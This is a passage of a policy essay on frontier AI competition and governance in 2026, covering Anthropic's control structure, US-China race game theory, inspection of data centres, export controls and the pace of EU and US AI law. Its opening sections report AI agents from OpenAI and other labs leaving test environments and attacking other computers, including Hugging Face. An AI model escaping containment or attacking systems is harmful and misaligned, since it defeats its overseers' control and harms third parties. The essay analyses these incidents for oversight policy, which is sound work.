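Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI's own investigators found the company had missed warning signs for weeks. A month later, *The New York Times* revealed that two employees had warned senior executives months before the incident. Marcus (2026) reproduces the opening of that story in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The employees had written that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could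 come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no further security measures.

This is the most direct evidence that a release date affected a safety decision, because executives gave the schedule as their reason. It doesn't prove that the monitoring those employees wanted would have stopped the attack, though OpenAI accepted that acting on earlier signals could have prevented it.

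Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their systems left test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge, according to *OpenAI Received Staff Warnings before Its AI Went out of Control* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* report. OpenAI had the most incidents, more than ten, and experts considered some of them the most troubling. Kokotajlo blamed OpenAI's poor security and careless training, but added that its rivals were not much better. Since all these companies face much the same commercial pressure, their similar failures fit the view that competition weakens precautions, but they also fit the simpler explanation that nobody yet knows how to contain such agents reliably.

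OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has a dedicated channel for staff concerns. He said it had slowed some of its research, and by the end of September it had also suspended the release of GPT-6.1. In October, three former safety employees who had helped investigate the incident published a letter about their dismissal. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. The two sides disagree about what happened, so the dismissals are not good evidence that the company punishes people for raising concerns.

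### Who could put safety ahead of profit

A company's directors usually answer to its shareholders, who can replace them if profits disappoint. Anthropic has tried to reduce this pressure on its directors. It is a *public benefit corporation*, which means that under Delaware law its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

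The duty to balance these interests protects directors who want to put safety first but doesn't require any director to do so, because it doesn't set how much weight each interest gets. Directors could cite the public purpose as a reason to go faster if they believed that a safety-minded company should stay in the lead, or as a reason to stop if they feared a catastrophe.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's duty to its public purpose might lead some investors to pay less for the shares, and described that duty as more important than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Anthropic sold its shares above the expected price range, though the resulting valuation was below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion. If investors did discount the shares because of the company's public purpose, the discount did not prevent a very large sale.

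Control of Anthropic depends on several kinds of shares with different powers.

| Who holds the shares | What they can decide | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Public investors | One vote per share on general matters | The founders can outvote them |
| Seven co-founders, through one company | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for a minority of directors | The trust elects the other directors |
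| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No authority over strategy or daily management |
| Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters | No general vote through these shares |
| Business partners | A financial stake, generally without votes | They can still bargain over chips and loans |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main safeguard. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and can replace most of the board, which could dismiss a chief executive who ignored a serious danger. But the trustees cannot order the company to delay a model. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the prospectus expressly denies them a role in strategy, so they influence the company mostly through the directors they choose and the advice they give.

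Their majority has also been weaker in practice than on paper. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust was entitled to fill four of the seven board seats in early October but had left one vacant. If its three directors had disagreed with the other three, Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the deciding vote. The agreement that governs the trust is not public. Mowshowitz adds that under the new arrangements the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks to him more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

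The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, which makes a revolt by outside shareholders very difficult. Selling more shares to the public does not reduce that percentage, so investors cannot gradually buy enough votes to demand faster growth. But if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their shares generally follow the votes of the public shareholders. If the founders disagreed about slowing down and the question came to a shareholder vote, outside investors could therefore gain influence they otherwise lack.

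KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes these arrangements as insulation from investor pressure, and reports that the board also has a committee for safety and risk. The arrangements protect Anthropic well from shareholders' votes, but the company still has to pay for chips and can still lose customers to a better model. The founders and employees also own shares that lose value if growth slows. The structure makes it harder for investors to remove leaders who are determined to put safety first, but if the leaders want to go faster, the trust can resist only by choosing different directors.

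### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can drive a *race to the bottom*, in which companies cut precautions to keep up with rivals. He proposes a *race to the top*, in which competition spreads good safety practice because a company can show that responsible practices work and then make its competitors want to copy them. He insists that this does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

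Amodei thinks safety practices can spread between companies through hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom chose it because of a particular safety practice. When one accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. Other developers can also adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Its public analyses of risk should help outsiders oversee the whole industry.

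The hiring argument is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. However, Amodei is describing his own company's success. He does not say how many practices spread, and rivals might have adopted some of them anyway.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving embedded evaluators access to the company without waiting for its rivals. Seventeen days later, the White House accord called for similar steps across the industry. Anthropic's example may have helped, but the attack on Hugging Face had also just given every developer and government a strong reason to want outside checks, so the timing alone does not show how much the example mattered.

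Anthropic's dispute with the federal government is better evidence that the company will sometimes give up business on principle. In February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after it would not agree to all lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August but that an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or avoid its products. The race to the top also requires competitors to follow Anthropic's example, and they might win the contracts by refusing.

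Competition should spread a safety practice when it costs less than the staff and customers it attracts are worth. Publishing a risk report and admitting a few evaluators are cheap by this standard, but slowing down is expensive. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, it would rise from $16.8 billion to $24.4 billion in the next three months. A delay that kept revenue flat would cost $7.6 billion in that quarter alone, and few companies would give up that much to improve their recruiting.

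Anthropic admitted embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but Mowshowitz concludes from its prospectus that it will not limit the pace of its model development on its own. Amodei opposes a pause but writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on the judgement of the company's leaders, and the company has warned investors that it may become harder to tell whether its models are aligned.

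Amodei admits to what he calls "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can more strongly influence others to adopt better practices, but by staying ahead it also speeds up the field. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate suggests that this drawback is now substantial. Whether the benefits outweigh it depends on how fast and how carefully other developers would have moved without Anthropic. Amodei believes his company's record supports the strategy and says it has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Critics can point out that after almost six years of Anthropic's example, OpenAI's executives still put a release date ahead of a request for better monitoring.

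## Rivalry between the United States and China

A common rule for American companies would slow the race among them, but it would not bind developers in China. In September, President Trump gave this as his reason for refusing to slow down. TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier* quotes him saying the United States was "leading China on AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way.

The argument that slowing down would give a rival the lead has four premises: China will not stop if the United States does, the American lead is small enough to lose during a delay, arriving second would be ruinous, and neither country could check whether the other was keeping a promise to slow down. If any of these is false, slowing down looks much less reckless. For example, a country with a long lead can delay without losing it, and a country that can inspect its rival can speed up again if the rival breaks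 its promise.

### Who makes the argument

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the government start a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this as a sign that many Americans believe a race is already under way. It also quotes Zuckerberg's August essay, which favours actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

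Amodei agrees that losing would be terrible but draws a different conclusion. He opposes a pause partly because, as he writes in his second essay, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wants the United States to slow down within the limits of its lead, while keeping advanced chips from China and seeking China's cooperation on safety.

The corresponding fear in China is that the United States wants to hold the country back. Asia Times reported that, before the two presidents met in Washington in September, Chinese state media and commentators claimed the Trump administration had sought AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. They expected tighter American controls to follow. Anyone who believes this has a reason to distrust American proposals for restraint, just as American officials distrust Chinese ones.

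### Whether China would stop

Beijing dismissed the September call for pacing as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. But Amodei's first essay had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world and asked Washington to keep its export controls. A government could reject a slowdown on those terms and still consider one on more equal terms.

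Chinese authorities have also expressed fears about advanced AI. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

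The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; 杨 and 王, 2026), reports that when the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said their countries should coordinate to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. Euronews contrasts their positions in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In public, at least, Trump has refused restraint more firmly than Xi.

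None of this commits a Chinese developer to slower progress. Safety standards can make products safer without slowing research, and Beijing gives up little by publishing a warning. Rendall and colleagues claim only that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", which is easier to defend than a claim that it would stop. They also worry that an American sprint could provoke the race it is meant to win. Offering a mutual slowdown is the obvious way to find out whether China would stop, but Trump has shown little interest. When he and Xi agreed on an AI alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

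### How large the lead is

Recent estimates of the lead range from three to eight months, but they measure different things. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used scores on a broad set of tests to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best publicly available closed models. He put the best open-weight model on 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity in October and found that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months.

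Both estimates compare open models with closed ones, so they measure the gap between the two countries only indirectly. They also leave out unreleased models that companies use internally. If American developers hold back more capable models than Chinese developers do, the real lead is longer than estimated. The AI Futures Project's figure of four to eight months is more relevant to the argument because it refers to the leading country's head start, but it is a judgment made for a scenario, not a measurement.

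How long a pause the leader could afford is a separate matter, because a follower that learns from the leader slows down once the leader stops. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out the difference. Part of the follower's progress comes from its own research, and the rest comes from ideas that spread from the leader. This spread closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it weakens as the follower gets close. If the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, it catches a leader that has stopped after

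ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that closes each month through borrowed ideas, and *u* is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own when the leader stops.

The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about 12 months to catch up. For a six-month lead to last 12 months, about 80% of the follower's progress would have to come from the leader, compared with 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the actual share. If Chinese developers relied entirely on their own research, a six-month lead would last only six months.

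On Gan's assumptions, a leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead by using a small share of its computing power for capability research. At equal capability, the follower's own research would advance at only 13% of the leader's full speed. Because research speed in this model rises with the square root of computing power, the leader could stay ahead by devoting 0.86% of its computing power to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If the leader devoted only 0.5%, the follower could overtake it after about 20 months. Even if the leader stayed ahead, its lead would shrink, leaving it less time to react to a later surprise.

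Gan's model also includes danger from the follower's AI. If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% for a joint pause. Even a small lead could therefore give the leader time to reduce the risk substantially. But slowing down alone can also make a catastrophe more likely. In Gan's example, a monthly limit on the danger from the leader's own AI has this effect because it delays the leader mostly near the end of the race, when the follower can catch up with a very capable and less safe system.

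These results depend on the strong assumption that the first country to build AI better than all human experts also ends the danger from its rival's programme, perhaps by intervening against it. A 24-month joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7% under this assumption, but the chance remains 79% without it because the follower goes on to finish its own less safe system.

### Whether arriving second is ruinous

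Some writers think the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the world. It might, for instance, find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, or build a perfect missile defence. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he thinks even superintelligence would struggle to defeat some countermeasures. Others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If they are right, coming second would harm a country but not ruin it.

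However, even a mistaken fear of domination could start a war. A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might strike early in a crisis. Governments might also automate decisions about nuclear weapons to save time, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. AI capability is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so each side could overestimate its own strength and expect to win.

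*AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 article in *Time* by the researcher Katja Grace, disputes the common description of the race between the two countries as a prisoner's dilemma. Grace argues that if a catastrophe would ruin both countries, the winner might gain nothing, so a country that expects its rival to hold back may prefer to hold back too.

Gan's payoffs for two countries can show when each side of the debate is right. Each country values its survival at 1 and control over the future at 4. They share control equally unless only one advances, in which case it takes full control. The chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each country therefore expects a payoff of 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

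The middle column below uses the same formulas but raises the chance of catastrophe to 50% if one country advances and 60% if both do. The last column keeps Gan's original chances of catastrophe but sets the value of survival at 4 and the value of control at 1.

| | Gan's example | AI is more dangerous | Survival matters more than control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 each | 2.5 each | 3.85 each |
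| One advances, one pauses | 3.2 and 0.6 | 1.7 and 0.3 | 3.2 and 3.0 |
| Both advance | 1.0 each | 0.4 each | 1.9 each |
| Best reply to a rival that pauses | Advance | Pause | Pause |
| Best reply to a rival that advances | Advance | Advance | Pause |

Gan's example is a prisoner's dilemma. When AI is more dangerous, each country does best by copying the other, a situation game theorists call a *stag hunt*. An agreement can then hold as long as each side trusts the other to keep it. When survival matters more than control, each country should pause even if its rival doesn't.

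People who fear domination more than an accident can reply that the table's value for control is too low. At the level of danger in the middle column, a country that values control four times as much as survival should pause even if it thinks there is only a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. A country that values control ten times as much should pause only if it is at least 72% sure that its rival will. Above twenty times, the prisoner's dilemma returns. This disagreement is partly about how dangerous AI is and partly about what a government thinks life under its rival would be worth. Gan offers no evidence for the values of survival and control, and says that none exists.

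Philip Root's 2026 paper for the research organisation RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, supports the same conclusion. Root starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would give the two countries the fastest economic growth, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike worsens the outcome. Cooperation becomes plausible only when Root adds the accumulating risk of misuse and of AI that escapes control.

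### What inspectors could check

Cooperation still depends on whether each country can see what the other is doing. Hardware is easiest to inspect. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, would have each country declare its computing power and let inspectors count its chips and audit its data centres. Developers could train models only in audited data centres and would have to make their research transparent. The two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040.

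A country could report all of its chips correctly and still break an agreement on how they are used, because developers use the same chips for customers, safety research and capability research. Measuring a data centre's power use from outside would help only a little. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of the declared capacity. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work under observed conditions, the figure could fall to 5.9%, but only under the most restrictive assumptions about the cheater. The agreement would therefore need to give inspectors access inside the data centres.

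Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. Gan's model includes the financial cost of inspections but leaves out this security risk, so it probably makes agreement look easier than it is.

### Why agreements get harder to check

Inspectors must also find a breach while there is still time to respond, and Gan shows that this gets harder as a pause goes on. The two countries stop making their models more capable but keep installing chips. If one of them later starts to cheat, it has more computing power than it had at the start and so reaches the other's level sooner.

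Gan calculates how good inspections must be to stop a follower from cheating. In the first column of the table above, a country that cheats without being caught gets 3.2, one that keeps its promise gets 2.5, and one that is caught in time gets 1.0, the same as in an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%. As a pause goes on, inspectors have fewer months to catch cheating in time.

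| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Rate of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 3.2% a month |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4% a month |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% a month |

Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with an open race, so it will not pay more than that for inspections. At the cost Gan assumes, that amount buys a detection rate of 5.6% a month. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, well short of the five years in Plan A. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Requiring both countries to do the same verified safety research extends the agreement from 18.9 months to 25.5. The example assumes that any cheating by the leader would take a fixed 12 months to succeed. If that time also shrinks, the agreement could fail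 earlier.

The exact dates mean little because Gan chose the costs and payoffs for illustration, but the reason for the decline is convincing. An agreement could counter the decline by freezing the number of chips as well as capability, an option the example leaves out. The cheater's computing power would then stop growing, but customers would have to do without the services that the extra chips could have provided.

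Deterrence also offers weak protection here. Inspections just good enough to make cheating unprofitable would still miss a determined cheater 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would require inspections six times as intense, more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for. However, cheating may achieve less than Gan assumes in his payoffs. In one of his simulations, the follower cheats throughout a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final capability level first after it restarts. In that case, cheating would matter only if the follower could do something decisive with its temporary lead.

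### Export controls as an alternative

American governments have tried to preserve the country's lead by denying China the best chips, which they can do without China's consent. In November, Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was the most advanced that Chinese companies could buy with a licence. He said they had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

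Chinese companies could get round the limits by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop this. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centre owners who could not get a licence would have to give up either their Chinese customers or access to advanced chips.

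Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has not lost all access yet, and a company has reason to stress the harm from rules it dislikes. Still, the estimate is more specific than most claims about what export controls achieve.

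Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of how long such controls might delay a follower. A follower that is six months behind and would otherwise catch up in 12 months would need a little over 16 if controls halved the speed of its own research. Halving that speed would require taking away three-quarters of the follower's computing power. Halving the rate at which ideas spread from the leader would cause about the same delay, so better security at American companies might slow China as much as a severe chip shortage would. The formula may understate the value of chip controls, since a follower also needs computing power to use borrowed ideas.

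Extra time makes the world safer only if somebody uses it for safety. Export controls slow Chinese developers but leave American ones racing each other, and Trump wants the lead in order to win, not to allow a slowdown. Amodei's proposal to combine controls with pacing AI development at home is more coherent. The controls could also make an agreement easier to enforce. In Gan's example, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

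The controls could also make China less willing to sign an agreement. One that preserved the American advantage in chips would require China to accept second place. Every new restriction also gives Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips, and if those chips became good enough, the United States could no longer use the controls to slow China or to bargain with it. Chinese commentators expected further American curbs to backfire, according to Asia Times, although they would have reason to say so whether or not it was true.

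On 16 October, China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it is unlikely to stop foreigners from using models such as Kimi, but it gives Beijing more say over what Chinese companies share in future. In early December, the US Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. The measures on both sides make a durable agreement harder to imagine. It is too early to tell whether the November rule has slowed Chinese progress or intensified the race.

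### What the two governments have agreed

In late September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both steps from the Chinese side. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

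A hotline could keep an accident from turning into a war. If AI agents escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a quick warning might persuade the victim that no government had ordered the attack. But Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the hotline or what each side would have to tell the other. A government that had secretly broken an agreement to slow down would also have no reason to report it.

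Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope of the agreement is unclear because he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The Chinese account of the meeting includes Xi's general appeal for human control but no mention of military decisions.

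Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Nothing they have announced so far limits how fast either country develops AI or allows either to inspect the other's data centres.

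## How long law takes, and how far AI moves meanwhile

As long as Washington and Beijing have no agreement limiting AI, binding rules have to come from individual governments, which usually take years to make them. The delay between a technology's arrival and working rules for it is called *regulatory lag*, and scholars have explained it in two ways.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that governments can easily change the course of a new technology but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. He advised favoring technologies and policies that are easy to reverse.

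Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert put more of the blame on institutions in their edited collection *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). They called regulatory lag "the pacing problem", which is also the book's subtitle. Marchant argued that many laws assume a technology will not change, and that legislatures, agencies and courts are getting slower at updating those laws.

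Faster procedures would shorten the lag if slow institutions cause it, but would only produce more laws aimed at the wrong problem if nobody knows enough yet. The European Union (EU) has had trouble with both slow institutions and a lack of knowledge in its AI Act.

### Seven years of the EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications. It also has a chapter on *general-purpose models*, like those behind ChatGPT. The dates below come mainly from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*; the date of Parliament's position comes from FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024).

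| Step | Date | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Member governments agree their position | 6 December 2022 | 20 |
| Parliament agrees its position | 14 June 2023 | 26 |
| The two sides reach a deal | 9 December 2023 | 32 |
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| The first bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
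| The Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside products apply | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

Lawmakers first have to notice a problem. EU leaders asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI in October 2020, but the proposal that followed had no chapter on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six days before the member governments settled their position on it. Officials also depend on companies for information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the phase of real enforcement").

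Reaching agreement took the longest, because member governments needed 20 months to settle their position and Parliament needed 26, and the two could negotiate only after that. The London think tank Chatham House reports that France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, successfully lobbied for weaker rules on the models underlying chatbots. After the two sides reached a deal, checking the text, voting on it and publishing it took another seven months.

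Drafting continued after the vote, because the Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. In May 2023 the Commission asked these bodies to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that they missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026. The Commission had not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models.

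Governments also have to hire people who can apply the law. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff when its powers began. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their enforcement contact point would be.

The European Commission's AI Office began enforcement by sending model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, five years and four months after the Act was proposed. Makers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's most demanding class, had to answer extra questions, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can now also evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide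 turnover, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### A law to postpone the law

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. With standards missing and companies complaining about the burden, the Commission proposed a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Member governments approved it on 29 June. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

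The final version delays the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months and the rules for AI inside products, such as medical devices, by 12 months. It also gives the AI Office wider supervisory powers and bans AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers added the ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI.

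The Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, about a fifth as long as the original Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated it from a larger package and hurried it through because of the August deadline. European institutions can therefore legislate in months when they face a fixed deadline, although postponing duties is easier to agree on than creating them. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes, which only gave Brussels more time.

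### How much computing power grew while the Act passed

Epoch AI estimated in May 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The EU AI Act took 3.28 years to go from proposal to entry into force. At those rates, training compute would have grown about 94-fold (4^3.28) to 196-fold (5^3.28) in that time.

Individual models fit this range. Training GPT-3, one of the largest models when the Commission made its proposal, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵, roughly 160 times as many. The final Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. No model was close to that threshold in 2021, but several had passed it by the time the Act entered into force.

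The law as a whole became less dated than the doublings suggest. A ban on social scoring means the same thing however much compute the scoring models use. But lawmakers had to create the chapter on general-purpose models partway through the legislative process, and its rules depend on what the technology can do.

### California and New York

American states have moved faster with narrower laws. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties.

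| Law | Introduced | Signed | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | 39 months |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

California's total leaves out an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Newsom vetoed that September. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener added their main ideas to SB 53 in July 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto. Counted from the first bill, California's total is 23 months.

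New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, after about three months. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes until December. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, giving companies another year to prepare.

Both states saved time by requiring less than the EU did. A company can publish its safety plan without waiting for a technical standard, and the state doesn't need a large staff of model testers to read it. The drawback is that neither law lets officials block the release of a dangerous model.

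### Federal attempts to override the states

While the states legislated, Republicans in Congress tried to stop them. In 2025 they put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Common Dreams notes that a House member proposed a shorter moratorium that September, and Quinlan (2025) reported another push in November in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. When that failed, Trump signed an executive order in December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the statutes stayed in force.

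In March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework that asked Congress to override state laws. Critics called it empty, but Chilson (2026), in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, defended it as a "term sheet", the outline of demands that opens a business negotiation.

Congress's most detailed proposal came on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the federal government would require audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group thought it did too little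 about the dangers of advanced AI.

The trade is hard to make because each side doubts it will get what it was promised. States would give up existing laws in exchange for federal audits that might come late or be understaffed. Developers would accept the audits in exchange for a three-year suspension of state laws, after which the states could regulate again.

### Where federal law stood in December 2026

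No federal statute limited frontier AI in early December. Trump had issued an executive order on 2 June inviting companies to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* describes this as a chance for officials to look for cybersecurity threats. The scheme is voluntary, and the administration kept its testing rules private. Smaller developers objected, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. On 9 September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, asked Trump to release the rules.

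Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by then, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Three of them show how widely the proposals differed.

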